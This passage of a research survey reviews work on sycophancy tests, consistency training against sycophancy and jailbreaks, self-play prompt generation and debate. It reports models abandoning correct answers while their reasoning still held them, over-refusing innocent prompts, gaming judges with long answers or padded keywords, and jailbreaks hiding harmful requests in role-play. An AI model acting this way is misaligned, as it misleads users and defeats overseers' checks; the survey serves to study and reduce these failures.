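*SPINE* (Tang, Wei and colleagues, 2026) applies more pressure than a single opinion in a prompt, by having Claude Sonnet 5 play a persistent, mistaken user. The conversation opens with a question that assumes something false, such as that traffic lights detect cars with weight sensors in the road. After each reply, the simulated user picks one of 24 tactics, 23 of them fallacies, and writes a one-sentence challenge. This continues for up to 25 turns, or until the tested model collapses, meaning it asserts the false claim as a general truth in its own voice.

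Tang and colleagues used 100 questions with false factual assumptions and 100 advice requests based on stereotypes. The table shows the percentage of conversations in which each commercial model had collapsed. These figures include conversations in which the model never gave the correct position (2% to 8% for the factual questions and none for the stereotypes).

| Model | Facts, by turn 5 | Facts, by turn 25 | Stereotypes, by turn 5 | Stereotypes, by turn 25 |
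|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 51 | 97 | 41 | 62 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 50 | 92 | 30 | 55 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 42 | 74 | 9 | 21 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 25 | 65 | 0 | 20 |

All four models were less sycophantic about stereotypes than about facts. Tang and colleagues suggest that this is because harmlessness training penalises endorsing a stereotype, while no comparable training teaches a model to stand by a fact. That is a reasonable guess, but the two sets of questions may differ in other ways.

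Against DeepSeek on the factual questions, the adaptive user produced collapse in 50% of conversations by turn 5, compared with 20% for a fixed script. Limiting the adaptive user to four strategies cut its rate to 33%. Replacing Sonnet 5 with a weaker model lowered the rate only slightly by turn 5, from 50% to 46%, but lowered it from 92% to 75% by turn 25.

The model's position weakened after 44% of the turns that used emotional appeals, compared with 20% for faulty logic and 22% for plain disagreement. But the simulated user chose its own tactics, and may have used emotional appeals mainly when the model's position was already wavering.

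As with repeated attacks, a judge's false alarms add up over 25 turns. A judge that wrongly reported a collapse on 1% of turns would report at least one in 22% of conversations, even if the model never gave way. Claude Sonnet 5 was also the judge here. A human annotator checked 100 turns, half of which it had marked as collapses, and agreed with it on 88. The strict definition of collapse should limit false alarms, and no plausible error rate explains figures above 90%, but I would put less weight on the 20% and 21% in the last column.

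Some models write out their reasoning before they answer. Tang and colleagues could examine this reasoning in four models, and the correct position still appeared there in 50% to 89% of collapses, depending on the model and the type of question. In the traffic-light conversation, DeepSeek wrote in its reasoning that agreeing would be a lie and planned a corrective note, but left the note out of its reply. Such cases are failures of honesty, so teaching the model more facts about traffic lights would not help.

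### Bad advice given to agents

For agents, which carry out tasks with tools, a paired test can compare results instead of answers. In *XYEval*, Wu, Li and colleagues (2026) added a plausible but wrong suggestion to each task in six existing benchmarks. They phrased it as an opinion ("I think the issue is in...") rather than an order. The tasks and scoring stayed the same, so an agent could ignore the suggestion and still get full marks. The table gives scores without and with the suggestion on three of the benchmarks.

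| Model | Customer service (τ²-bench) | Software repair (SWE-bench Verified) | Command-line tasks (Terminal-Bench) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 88.8 → 65.8 | 77.2 → 68.8 | 67.4 → 36.0 |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 91.4 → 67.2 | 79.8 → 71.4 | 67.4 → 53.9 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 89.2 → 79.2 | 90.0 → 75.5 | 67.9 → 61.7 |
| GPT 5.5 | 89.1 → 68.8 | 80.5 → 64.0 | 76.5 → 58.0 |

Across five models and six benchmarks, bad advice lowered the score in every case but one. These agents could often have tested the suggestion, for example by running the code, so their errors are harder to excuse than those of a chatbot answering from memory. Warning them to watch for misguided suggestions helped only partly. In customer service, performance fell further when the simulated user demanded a detailed explanation before accepting a better solution.

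The drops are less useful for ranking the models. On Terminal-Bench, each Gemini model received suggestions it had written itself, while Claude and GPT received suggestions from Gemini 3.5 Flash. A model may be especially likely to accept its own mistakes.

For attacker–defender training, this set-up has an advantage over conversation because a test suite already measures whether the agent succeeded. An attacker could write the bad advice and receive as its reward the difference between the agent's scores with and without it. Impossible tasks would give the attacker no reward, since the agent fails them either way.

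### Training the model to answer both prompts alike

A paired test can also supply training data. In *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks*, Irpan, Turner and colleagues (2025) trained Google's Gemma and Gemini models to ignore the user's opinion.

1. The model answers a clean prompt, such as "What is 2+2? (A): 5, (B): 4", and the researchers save its answer.
2. They make a wrapped prompt by adding an opinion in favour of a wrong option: "I like answer A, but what do you think?"
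3. They train the model to give the saved answer to the wrapped prompt.

Nobody needs to mark the saved answer as right or wrong. This version, which Chua and colleagues had introduced earlier, is called bias-augmented consistency training (BCT). Irpan and colleagues also tried activation consistency training (ACT), which trains the model's internal activations rather than its answers. The activations on the wrapped prompt are trained to match those on the clean one, over the text that the two prompts share at the end.

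For comparison, they used the preference-training method DPO on the same material, with the saved answer as the preferred one and the model's answer to the wrapped prompt as the rejected one. Each cell below shows how often the model avoided the user's wrong suggestion, then its accuracy on the unmodified questions, both as percentages. The questions come from MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam.

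| Model | Before training | DPO | BCT | ACT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 48.9 / 61.0 | 72.0 / 60.9 | 61.7 / 61.6 | 64.0 / 58.6 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 70.4 / 76.9 | 71.9 / 77.2 | 80.0 / 78.7 | 82.4 / 77.7 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 62.1 / 65.9 | 66.1 / 65.3 | 74.0 / 66.0 | 73.3 / 66.5 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 67.8 / 81.4 | 72.5 / 82.9 | 79.5 / 82.3 | 80.1 / 83.3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 86.0 / 90.3 | 73.0 / 89.6 | 89.2 / 89.1 | 86.7 / 87.8 |

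BCT made every model less sycophantic and lowered accuracy by at most about one point. DPO worked best on the smallest model but made Gemini more sycophantic. Gemini improved by only three points with BCT, partly because it had less room to improve. The sycophancy score is also slightly imprecise, because it counts a model as following the user even if the model would have picked the wrong option anyway.

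Training works better when the saved answers come from the model being trained. When Irpan and colleagues used old answers from GPT-3.5 Turbo instead, Gemini's accuracy fell from 90.3% to 66.4%.

The same procedure works on jailbreaks. The clean prompt is a plain harmful request, and the wrapped prompt hides that request in a role-play or a long list of innocent requests. The researchers kept only cases where the model refused the clean prompt and complied with the wrapped one, about 800 to 1,300 for each model. These are the results for Gemini 2.5 Flash, in percent.

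| Training | Attacks that succeed (ClearHarm) | Innocent but suspicious-looking prompts answered (WildJailbreak) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 67.8 | 98.1 |
| DPO | 3.5 | 63.8 |
| BCT | 2.9 | 73.1 |
| ACT | 52.2 | 95.2 |

With BCT, the model resisted nearly all the attacks. It refused fewer innocent requests than with DPO, but still more than a quarter of them. The training data contained no innocent requests that resemble harmful ones, and Irpan and colleagues expect that adding some would fix this. Self-RedTeam uses benign seeds for the same purpose.

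Consistency training teaches the model to respond to wrapped prompts as it does to clean ones, whether or not those responses are good. For jailbreaks, the researchers could remove the cases in which the model complied with the plain request. For sycophancy, they did not remove wrong answers, so the method also trains the model to repeat its wrong answers when the prompt is wrapped.

### Would searching for wrappers help?

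Irpan and colleagues prepared their wrappers in advance rather than training against an attacker that looks for new ones as the model improves. Their results therefore don't show whether such a search would help further.

SPINE gives some reason to expect that it would. Within five turns, an adaptive user got DeepSeek to abandon its position more than twice as often as a fixed script did, so a model trained only on simple wrappers may still have weaknesses that an attacker could find. But SPINE measures how many failures a search finds, not how much a model learns from them. In the safety experiments, the benefit of a moving attacker varied a lot.

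Rewarding the attacker whenever the answer changes would also encourage it to invent convincing evidence, as on the MASK test for lying, and training the model on the attacker's findings would teach it to ignore evidence. To prevent this, developers would have to restrict the attacker to wrappers that give no reason to change the answer. A judge could check this by reading the wrapper alone, which is easier than checking the answer, but an attacker trained to get past the judge would look for arguments that the judge doesn't recognise as arguments.

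A fair experiment would train three copies of one model on the same number of examples each: one on fixed wrappers, one on wrappers found against a frozen copy, and one on wrappers found against the model as it learns. It would then test all three on unfamiliar kinds of pressure and on users with a valid correction. The valid corrections are needed because a model that had learned to ignore all users might otherwise score best.

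### Models that stop listening

The fallback response for sycophancy is never to yield to the user. A model that ignores everything the user says about the answer gets a perfect score on a paired test. *Sycophancy Mitigation Through Reinforcement Learning with Uncertainty-Aware Adaptive Reasoning Trajectories* (Beigi, Shen and colleagues, 2025) reports that earlier remedies often made models unyielding in this way, so that they rejected correct statements from users and stubbornly defended wrong answers.

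To detect the problem, a test has to track the direction of each change. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (Yang, Zehr and colleagues, 2026) uses the SycEval benchmark's distinction between regressive changes, which go from a right answer to a wrong one, and progressive changes, which go from wrong to right.

An invented example shows why both rates matter. Suppose a model answers 80 of 100 questions correctly. When a user objects, it abandons 30% of its right answers and corrects 60% of its wrong ones. If users object to every answer, it loses 24 right answers and gains 12, ending with 68, while a model that never yields keeps its 80. But real users presumably object more often when the model is wrong. If they object to 10% of its right answers and 60% of its wrong ones, the yielding model loses 2.4 right answers on average and gains 7.2. It ends with 84.8, compared with 80 for the model that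 never yields. An attacker that only pushes for wrong answers never makes the valid objections that would reveal this difference.

Yang and colleagues focus on the regressive rate, which they measured at successive stages of training in three open models. For SmolLM3, it fell from 65.9% before the model was trained as an assistant to 42.6% in the released version. The model may have become better at judging objections or just less likely to change its answer. Distinguishing these would require the progressive rate. Some objections cited sources for the wrong answer, so some of the measured regressive sycophancy is models responding to apparent evidence.

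*Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* (Shapira, Cheng and Orgad, 2026) tested the trade-off more directly. It compared how often models adopt an answer suggested by the user with how often they adopt one suggested by a source described as trustworthy, such as an expert or a textbook. For half of the questions, the model had initially answered wrongly and the suggested answer was correct.

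| Model | Adopts the user's suggestion | Adopts the trustworthy source's suggestion |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 21% | 27% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 78% | 98% |

Opus 5 would look far better than Sonnet 5 on an ordinary sycophancy test, but it also ignored most of the trustworthy sources and distinguished them less from a bare opinion (6 percentage points, compared with 20 for Sonnet 5). Simple remedies had the same drawback. Instructions to avoid sycophancy mentioned only the user, but they made models less likely to follow either the user or the source, and the two effects were closely correlated (0.87 in the commercial models). In open models, removing a tiny set of weights that support sycophancy also weakened the response to corrections from reliable sources.

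Shapira and colleagues conclude that models defer to users mostly because they give too much weight to any claim in the prompt, and less to gain approval. Telling a model that only an independent grader, not the user, would see its answer made little difference. In SPINE, however, models conceded while their own reasoning still contained the right answer, which suggests the opposite. Yao and colleagues identified two behaviours that may explain part of the conflict. Weighing a claim in the prompt comes from early training, while giving in to objections comes from later training and hardly depends on how sure the model was. This can't explain all of the conflict, because Shapira and colleagues found that more credible sources also had more influence when the claim came as a follow-up.

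A developer could counter over-correction by training on both pairs where the user offers only an opinion and the answer should stay the same, and pairs where the user offers good evidence and the answer should change. These would work like harmful and benign seeds. Building the second kind requires questions with known answers, or a judge that can tell good evidence from bad. Beigi and colleagues, for instance, reward a model for reaching the correct final answer, which requires a reference answer. Without the second kind, the paired test doesn't require knowing the truth, but the model may become stubborn.

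### Advice on personal conflicts

Questions about a quarrel with a partner or a colleague have no reference answer, so Myra Cheng and colleagues use human consensus as the standard. Their benchmark, ELEPHANT, as Yang and colleagues describe it, includes 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong. In all of these posts, the community decided that they were, so a model that clears the poster counts as sycophantic. For open-ended advice, GPT-4o judges whether a reply validates the user's feelings, avoids direct guidance or accepts the user's assumptions, and it scores human replies the same way for comparison. Cheng and colleagues also reported in *Science* in 2026 that sycophantic models weaken people's prosocial intentions and increase their dependence.

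Comparing models with people helps show whether models validate too much, since some validation is normal and kind. But a forum's verdict is a weak stand-in for truth. The voters know only the author's side of the story, and people outside the forum may disagree with them about, for example, what adult children owe their parents. A model trained to match the verdicts would learn the forum's morals as well as its candour. It could also learn to blame everyone who asks, unless the training data included many authors whom the forum had judged not to be at fault.

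ELEPHANT also contains a paired test that relies less on the community's verdict. It takes 1,591 posts whose writers the community had cleared and retells each from the other party's point of view. Clearing both tellers counts as siding with whoever is speaking. Some quarrels are nobody's fault, but the model can't say so because it may answer only that the teller is or is not in the wrong. As with the factual pairs, there is also an easy way to pass, which here is to blame both tellers.

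Progress on factual sycophancy doesn't seem to carry over to sycophancy in personal advice. In all three model families that Yang and colleagues studied, the first stage of assistant training lowered the rate of regressive changes on the factual test but raised the ELEPHANT score, from 41.2% to 76.6% for SmolLM3. The size of the rise is uncertain because the untrained models received a simpler prompt and often wrote incoherent replies, which the researchers excluded. Still, a developer who tracked only the factual test would have missed the increase in flattery.

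## Generating hard questions to train helpfulness and instruction following

An attacker rewarded for the other model's low scores can win by writing impossible requests, so training for helpfulness needs a different reward. Several research groups still use a model to write the prompts, but reward it for finding questions that the other model could answer better than it usually does. "Question writer" is a better name for this model than "attacker", because it is no longer rewarded simply for making the other model fail.

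### Rewarding room for improvement

Suppose a model answers each of three prompts three times, and a judge scores every answer between 0 and 1. The prompts and scores below are invented.

| Prompt | Scores | Average | Best minus average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy: explain what a mortgage is | 0.9, 0.8, 0.9 | 0.87 | 0.03 |
| Hard but solvable: plan a week of cheap vegetarian meals for a diabetic | 0.9, 0.2, 0.3 | 0.47 | 0.43 |
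| Impossible: build a working submarine around one scuba tank | 0.1, 0.1, 0.1 | 0.10 | 0 |

An attacker rewarded for low scores would choose the submarine question, where all three answers are equally bad. A question writer rewarded for the gap between the best score and the average would choose the meal plan question, where one good answer in three shows that the model can do much better than it usually does. Training needs this gap too, because the model learns by imitating the good answer and avoiding the poor ones, and three equally bad answers give it nothing to compare.

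The gap estimates regret, which Dennis and colleagues used to reward their maze-building adversary. Measuring regret exactly requires the best obtainable reward, which nobody knows for a meal plan, so the estimate uses the best of the model's own answers instead. It therefore misses some prompts that are just out of reach. If the model succeeds on one attempt in ten, all three attempts fail 73% of the time, and the prompt then looks impossible. With ten attempts this happens only 35% of the time, but testing each prompt takes more compute. Extra attempts don't help if only a better model could solve the prompt.

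### eva: choosing prompts by regret

Ye, Agarwal and colleagues (2024), in *Scalable Reinforcement Post-Training Beyond Static Human Prompts*, brought this idea to the general training of language models with a method called eva. In theory, it is a game in which a question writer looks for prompts with high regret and the answering model tries to reduce its regret:

regret on prompt *x* = best average reward any policy could get on *x* − the model's average reward on *x*

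At an equilibrium, the model minimizes its largest regret across all prompts. Impossible prompts made the safety theorem's guarantee worthless for helpfulness, but they don't weaken this guarantee because their regret is zero.

In practice, Ye and colleagues don't train the question writer, because training it directly on regret can be unstable. They approximate it with a loop:

1. Estimate. The model gives several answers to each prompt in a collection, a reward model scores them, and the gap between the scores gives the prompt's estimated regret.
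2. Sample. The program draws prompts with a probability proportional to that estimate. Of the three prompts above, it would draw the meal plan 93% of the time and the submarine never.
3. Evolve. A language model rewrites the drawn prompts into more demanding or more varied ones.
4. Train. The model answers the new prompts and learns from the scores, and the loop starts again.

eva uses the best score minus the average when it rewrites prompts continuously during training, and the best minus the worst when it works in separate rounds. The second version would give 0.1, 0.7 and 0 in the example. Ye and colleagues chose each version because it worked well in their experiments.

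The researchers trained Google's gemma-2-9b-it, starting from 10,000 mostly human-written prompts. The main test was Arena-Hard, in which a judging model compares the trained model's answers to 500 difficult questions with those of an older GPT-4. These are the results with DPO.

| Training | Arena-Hard win rate (%) |
|---|---|
| None | 41.3 |
| One round on human prompts | 51.6 |
| Second round on new human prompts | 59.8 |
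| Second round on rewritten prompts, chosen evenly | 57.5 |
| Second round on rewritten prompts, favouring low average scores | 56.7 |
| Second round on rewritten prompts, favouring low regret | 52.3 |
| Second round on rewritten prompts, favouring high regret (eva) | 60.1 |

eva raised the score from 51.6% to 60.1%, but most of that gain doesn't depend on regret. A second round of training on evenly chosen prompts reached 57.5%, so regret accounts for the last 2.6 points, and with 500 questions a difference of that size could be partly chance. New human prompts did almost as well as eva with DPO, although eva led by six points with another algorithm, SimPO. The most important result here is that favouring prompts with low scores did slightly worse than choosing evenly, while favouring those with high regret did better.

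With RLOO, an algorithm that trains on answers the model generates during training, the win rate rose from 52.6% to 62.4%. That was about as good as ordinary training on six times as many human prompts. This version of eva keeps generating prompts after the human ones run out, so some of the gain may come from longer training.

ArmoRM, a reward model with eight billion parameters, scored the answers in training, and a version of GPT-4 picked the winning answers on Arena-Hard. If both favour longer answers, the trained model can score higher by writing more. Results on another test, AlpacaEval, suggest that this happened in the DPO run, where the raw win rate rose from 51.7% to 55.5% but the length-corrected rate rose only from 55.0% to 55.4%. The RLOO result looks sounder because its length-corrected rate rose from 54.2% to 61.0%.

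Ye and colleagues treat the reward model as always right. They found that eva gained more from better reward models, and they acknowledge that rewritten prompts can move away from the prompts the reward model was built for.

### Language Self-Play: questions without human prompts

In 2025 Kuba and colleagues removed the human prompts as well. In their Language Self-Play, the game that produced the submarine request, one model both asks and answers the questions, and the asking role is rewarded when the answers score low. The reported experiments used Skywork-Reward-V2, a three-billion-parameter reward model, as the judge. With an older reward model, some runs had collapsed because the answering role learned to reply to most questions in Python code, whether or not the user wanted it.

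Two measures keep the questions sensible. A penalty for straying from the starting model discourages meaningless strings of text. The starting model also assigns the quality score that both roles receive, giving one point for each of seven criteria, including a clear task, a specific instruction and a useful answer.

These guards should work better against gibberish than against impossible requests. A request for a submarine can be clear and specific, so the writer can earn points for it regardless of the quality of the answer. In the sample exchange, the model conceded that the project might be impossible but designed the submarine anyway. It said the pressure at 100 metres is about 1,000 times the pressure at sea level, when the true figure is about 11 times.

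Kuba and colleagues trained Llama 3.2 3B and had GPT-4o compare its answers with the original model's on AlpacaEval. An unimproved model would win about a third of the time, since ties are possible. The trained model won 40.6% of comparisons after self-play and 40.9% after reinforcement learning on existing prompts. Adding self-play after reinforcement learning raised the win rate to 43.1%, but adding it without the quality score lowered the rate to 40.0%.

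The extra gain was uneven. The win rate rose from 28.7% to 46.3% on Vicuna, which has open-ended conversational questions, but fell on Koala, which has typical questions to chatbots. Kuba and colleagues think this is because the questions the model writes for itself are orderly in style. A helpful assistant must also handle the untidy questions that people send.

### SCOPE: medium difficulty and a hidden document

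Another way to avoid both easy and impossible questions is to reward medium difficulty. In *Self-Questioning Language Models*, Chen, Prabhudesai and colleagues (2025) give the question writer one point if some but not all of the model's answers agree, and nothing otherwise. The most common answer counts as correct. Training this way raised a small Qwen model's accuracy on three-digit multiplication from 79% to 95%. The method works for arithmetic because a program can check whether two answers match. Agreement is less useful for requests such as meal plans, where two good answers may have nothing in common.

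In *SCOPE* (May 2026), Kwan, Gema and colleagues adapt the idea to research questions, summaries, plans and other writing.

1. The question writer reads a Wikipedia article, searches for related material and writes a task.
2. The judge, a frozen copy of the starting model, checks that the task draws on the article and that it names people and things clearly enough to look up.
3. The judge reads the article and writes a rubric for the task.
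4. The answering model, which hasn't seen the article, searches for information and answers several times. The judge marks each criterion as met or not.
5. The question writer's reward is highest when the answers meet half of the rubric on average, and falls to zero when they meet all or none of it.

In the earlier example, the meal plan would earn 0.93, the mortgage question 0.27 and the submarine task 0.20. The submarine task earns more than 0 because its answers scored 0.1 rather than 0. Kwan and colleagues therefore train the answering model only on tasks with an average score between 0.2 and 0.8, which excludes both the submarine task and the mortgage question.

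This judge is no more capable than the model it started from, but it has the article, which the answering model doesn't, so it can check an answer against details it might not have known, such as a date or a sum of money. Kwan and colleagues compared SCOPE with reinforcement learning on about 9,000 existing prompts, using the same judging model. The table shows average scores on eight open-ended benchmarks, marked by GPT-5.4 mini.

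| Model | Before training | Existing prompts | SCOPE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 24.4 | 33.4 | 34.8 |
| Qwen3-8B | 37.7 | 41.5 | 43.1 |
| OLMo-3-7B | 30.7 | 39.0 | 38.5 |

SCOPE therefore did about as well as training on the existing prompts. But the gains averaged 11.1 points on research tasks and only 3.0 on health questions and requests from real users, which are closer to everyday helpfulness. The models mostly became better at finding and combining information, the skills the training tasks required.

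Both guards against cheating were necessary. When the researchers removed the checks on the task, the question writer drifted to generic tasks that ignored the article but still got middling scores, and Qwen3-8B ended at 37.4, slightly below where it had started. When they removed a penalty for long answers, the answering model wrote longer and longer answers because the judge tended to favour them. Training eventually collapsed, with a score of 32.8.

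The question writer also had to keep learning. When it was frozen after the first of three rounds, Qwen3-8B reached only 40.5. By the end of that run, Qwen3-8B was meeting 71% of the rubric on average, so the tasks had become too easy.

Writing the rubrics was harder than applying them. Varying the grader's size from 4 to 32 billion parameters changed the average by at most 0.7 points, but having a 4-billion-parameter model write the rubrics lowered it by 2.8 points. Its rubrics often left out the facts in the article, so almost any answer on the right subject could satisfy them.

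Tasks for agents can be checked more strictly. *Explorer-Zero* (Liu, Belli and colleagues, October 2026) makes the question writer complete its own task before giving it to another agent. A program saves the state the writer reached, such as a changed calendar entry, and later compares the other agent's result with it. This rules out impossible tasks and needs no judging model. On AppWorld, a test of agents that operate applications, an agent trained this way completed 59.7% of tasks, compared with 62.7% for one trained on human-written tasks. The method doesn't work for advice or essays, where a good answer need not match the one the writer produced.

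### G-Zero: a reward without a judge

Huang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *G-Zero*, use no judge during training. Their question writer produces a question and a short hint. The answering model first answers without the hint, and the program then measures how much less probable that answer becomes once the model sees the hint:

δ = average over the answer's tokens of [log P(token | question) − log P(token | question, hint)]

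Suppose the question is how to request a pay rise, and the hint is to mention what similar jobs pay. If the first answer left this out, the hint makes that answer less probable, so δ is positive. If the answer already included it, δ is close to zero. If the average probability per token (a word or piece of a word) falls from 0.50 to 0.45, δ is about 0.11.

The question writer's reward is δ minus penalties for long hints and repeated questions. The model then answers the question again with the hint, and DPO trains it to prefer the new answer to the old one when it sees only the question. Huang and colleagues keep only the answer pairs whose δ is in the lower half, partly because a hint with a very large effect may give away the answer.

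But a large δ shows only that the hint changed the answer, which both true and false hints can do. Sycophancy tests measure a similar shift in probabilities after someone adds a suggestion, and there a large shift can be a fault. G-Zero's training doesn't check that the second answer is better. The paper's mathematical guarantee assumes this, since the guarantee depends on few of the preference labels being wrong.

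The gains were small. After two rounds, Qwen3-8B's average over seven scores rose from 34.0 to 35.4, and Llama 3.1 8B's from 42.8 to 43.9. Llama's length-corrected win rate on AlpacaEval rose from 24.1% to 27.9%, but Qwen's fell from 8.9% to 8.5%. Qwen improved most in mathematics, although most of the training pairs concerned advice, writing and other open-ended tasks. Huang and colleagues conclude that the model learned a more structured way of answering, which would explain the gain in mathematics.

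### J-Zero: training the judge too

In J-Zero, Chu and colleagues also train the judge but still reward the question writer for low scores, so it would earn 0.9 for the submarine and only 0.53 for the meal plan. J-Zero penalizes repeated or badly formatted tasks, but its main protection is to filter the tasks afterwards. It generates a large pool and trains the answering model only on the tasks whose answers vary most in score, which would keep the meal plan and discard the submarine. The question writer can still learn to write impossible tasks, which would fill the pool with useless ones.

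The judge learns from pairs that favour answers assembled from subtasks and from pairs that favour the answering model's response over the question writer's attempt at its own task. In the second kind, the answering model's response should be better because only that model was trained to answer. Chu and colleagues asked Claude Opus 4.8 how often the favoured answer was better. The answering model's response beat the question writer's in 87.9% of clear cases at the start and about 66% later. The assembled answer won in only 21.1% at the start, so most of those labels were wrong, but it won in roughly 70% to 80% later, once the model could solve the subtasks reliably.

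The next table gives average scores on three benchmarks of open-ended tasks.

| Model | Before training | G-Zero | J-Zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Base | 9.6 | 10.9 | 20.8 |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | 13.2 | 15.3 | 23.4 |

With a frozen judge, the smaller model kept pace with the full method for about three rounds and then levelled off at 16.4, while the full method was still improving after ten.

These are the largest gains from self-written questions on open-ended tasks, but they are weaker evidence about helpfulness for two reasons. First, the starting models had not yet been trained as assistants, so they had easy improvements to make. Second, although "zero" in the name refers to training data, the judge started as an existing reward model that had been trained on preference data. The method therefore refines an existing judge and doesn't show how to create one from scratch.

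Self-written questions also tend to become less varied over time. Yu, Liang and colleagues (2025) report in *Guided Self-Evolving LLMs with Minimal Human Supervision* that self-play without guidance often levels off or gets worse, as models reinforce their own biases and return to familiar questions. They showed the question writer up to five human examples at a time and mixed human questions into training. An 8-billion-parameter Qwen model trained this way averaged 56.7 on reasoning tests, compared with 53.7 after self-play without human examples. These tests had known answers, but adding a few real user requests might also help with the style problem that Kuba and colleagues found.

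### Instructions that code can check and instructions it can't

*Replay Failures as Successes* (2025) divides the constraints in instruction following into hard constraints, such as length and format, which a program can verify, and soft constraints, such as style and coherence, which need a judge that understands the text. A request for "a friendly apology in under 80 words" contains one of each.

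A question writer can make hard constraints more difficult to satisfy without making them harder to check. In *IFDECORATOR* (2025), a model repeatedly rewrites an instruction together with the code that checks it. Another model answers the instruction several times, and the program keeps the pair only if the share of passing answers falls within a set range. This excludes trivial instructions and contradictory ones, which no answer can satisfy.

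A response can pass the check without doing what the user wanted. If a user asks for a story that mentions a lighthouse three times, a model can write any story and add "lighthouse, lighthouse, lighthouse" at the end. *IFDECORATOR* therefore adds a separate check of the user's intent, and sets traps that reveal when a model is exploiting the checking code. Checking intent still requires judgment, even when a program can verify the constraint itself.

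Models can also learn to pass the tests without learning the general skill. Pyatkin, Malik and colleagues (2025), in *Generalizing Verifiable Instruction Following*, found that most models had overfitted to the few constraints in existing benchmarks and did poorly on new ones. They wrote 58 new constraints for testing and 29 for training, each with code to check it, and found that reinforcement learning with such checks improved performance considerably. A question writer that only combines familiar constraints would probably lead to the same overfitting, but one that invents new kinds needs new checking code each time. In *VerIF* (2025), a language model writes this code, which saves labour but can introduce mistakes into the checks.

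*SEIF* (May 2026), by Ren, He and colleagues, is the most direct test of self-play on both kinds of constraint. A question writer adds constraints to ordinary instructions, and its reward is the share of them that the answering model fails to meet. The reward is zero if a filter finds that the constraints conflict or make no sense. The judge and the filter are frozen copies of the latest answering model.

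Without the filter, the question writer could reliably get reward by writing constraints that conflict. If two of four constraints contradict each other, even the best possible answer fails one, so the question writer gets at least 0.25 every time. But the filter is no better at detecting subtle conflicts than the model it was copied from.

The table shows scores before and after three rounds. IFEval tests hard constraints, while WritingBench tests writing, where a program can't check most of what matters.

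| Model | IFEval | WritingBench |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 43.6 → 47.5 | 44.8 → 45.6 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 73.9 → 78.6 | 57.2 → 63.8 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 73.8 → 78.4 | 47.5 → 47.4 |
| Distill-Qwen-14B | 74.9 → 80.0 | 61.0 → 62.1 |
| R1-0528-Qwen3-8B | 79.7 → 81.9 | 76.1 → 76.5 |

All five models improved by two to five points on constraints that code can check, but only one improved much at writing. One explanation is that a model can recognise a missed word limit in its own work more reliably than a wrong tone, though there may be others. With a question writer that didn't learn, the 7-billion-parameter Qwen scored 75.9 on IFEval, so more than half of its gain depended on harder instructions.

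The IFEval gains are good evidence because the judge that guided the training doesn't score IFEval. Self-RedTeam's safety game, by contrast, lowered IFEval scores. J-Zero, which used a reward model as its judge, also raised average IFEval scores, from 47.4 to 59.0 for the smaller Qwen model and from 54.7 to 61.8 for the larger one. Again, part of that gain may come from turning an untrained model into something like an assistant.

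### When noise looks like regret

A gap between scores may reflect the judge's uncertainty rather than the difference in quality that the case for regret assumes. Suppose a user writes "Say something nice for my sister", and the model produces a toast, a poem and a text message. All three are equally good guesses at what the user wants, but the judge scores them 0.9, 0.5 and 0.3. The best score exceeds the average by 0.33, so eva would treat the prompt as having plenty of room for improvement.

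Random errors in the judge's scores produce such gaps even when the prompt is clear. If the errors follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.2, the best score among three equally good answers will be 0.17 above their mean on average. That is five times the gap for the mortgage question. With ten answers the average gap grows to 0.31, because the best of ten scores is more likely to be a lucky one. Sampling more answers therefore helps find hard prompts but also widens the gaps caused by noise.

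The false flags that an attacker can exploit in a harm classifier have the same origin, but the damage here is different. DPO treats the toast as the better answer and the text message as the worse one. The model learns nothing useful from the pair if the judge's preference was random, but if the judge always prefers formal answers, the model learns to write toasts for people who wanted a text message.

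Rewarding medium difficulty doesn't avoid the problem. A judge that guesses on every criterion will pass about half of them, which earns SCOPE's question writer the highest possible reward. When SCOPE was run without checks on its tasks, the question writer found vague tasks that got middling scores, and the answering model got worse. This is the closest thing to direct evidence for the objection. J-Zero has the same weakness because it chooses tasks whose scores vary widely.

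The evidence from eva is mixed. Favouring prompts with high regret worked better than choosing evenly, so noise didn't overwhelm the signal in that experiment. But Ye and colleagues also tried favouring prompts whose scores had high variance, a closely related measure, and this gave an Arena-Hard win rate of 54.8%, compared with 57.5% for choosing evenly. If regret finds good prompts because their scores are spread out, favouring variance should have helped too. The difference could be chance, or favouring variance may have put too much weight on the prompts that the reward model scored least reliably.

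A developer can reduce random noise by scoring each answer several times. Averaging nine independent scores would shrink the false gap of 0.17 to about 0.06. Repeated scoring doesn't help with a reward model such as ArmoRM, which gives the same text the same score every time. A better method is to choose the best answer with one judge and measure the gap with another. If the answers are equally good and the two judges' errors are unrelated, the gap will average zero under the second judge.

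Some ambiguous prompts should stay in training, because real users often send them. A good reply to the request about the sister might offer a short message and ask what the occasion is. A rubric that gives credit for this would make the prompt useful, because there would be a real difference between good and bad answers. A preference that both judges share, such as one for longer answers, is a harder problem because the second judge would confirm the false gap.

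## Debate as help for a judge weaker than the models it judges

Most of the methods so far depend on a judge that can tell a good answer from a bad one, and a judge weaker than the model it scores often can't. A developer can help such a judge by having a second model argue against the answer, so the judge has to assess one specific objection instead of the whole answer. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed this as a way for people to supervise AI systems that know more than they do.

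### The proposal

In the basic game, two models see a question and each states an answer. They then take turns making short statements, and a judge picks the model that gave the most true and useful information. The game is zero-sum. Nobody assigns sides, so both models may give the same answer. A single model can play both parts in training, and afterward it can answer questions without a debate.

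The proposal rests on the claim that lying is harder than refuting a lie. If so, a model trained to win does best by being honest. Irving and colleagues treat the claim as one to test for each kind of question. They tested it informally with a photo of a cat or a dog that two debaters could see and the judge couldn't. Each debater could reveal a single pixel. The liar had to invent details that fitted everything already said about the photo, and usually lost.

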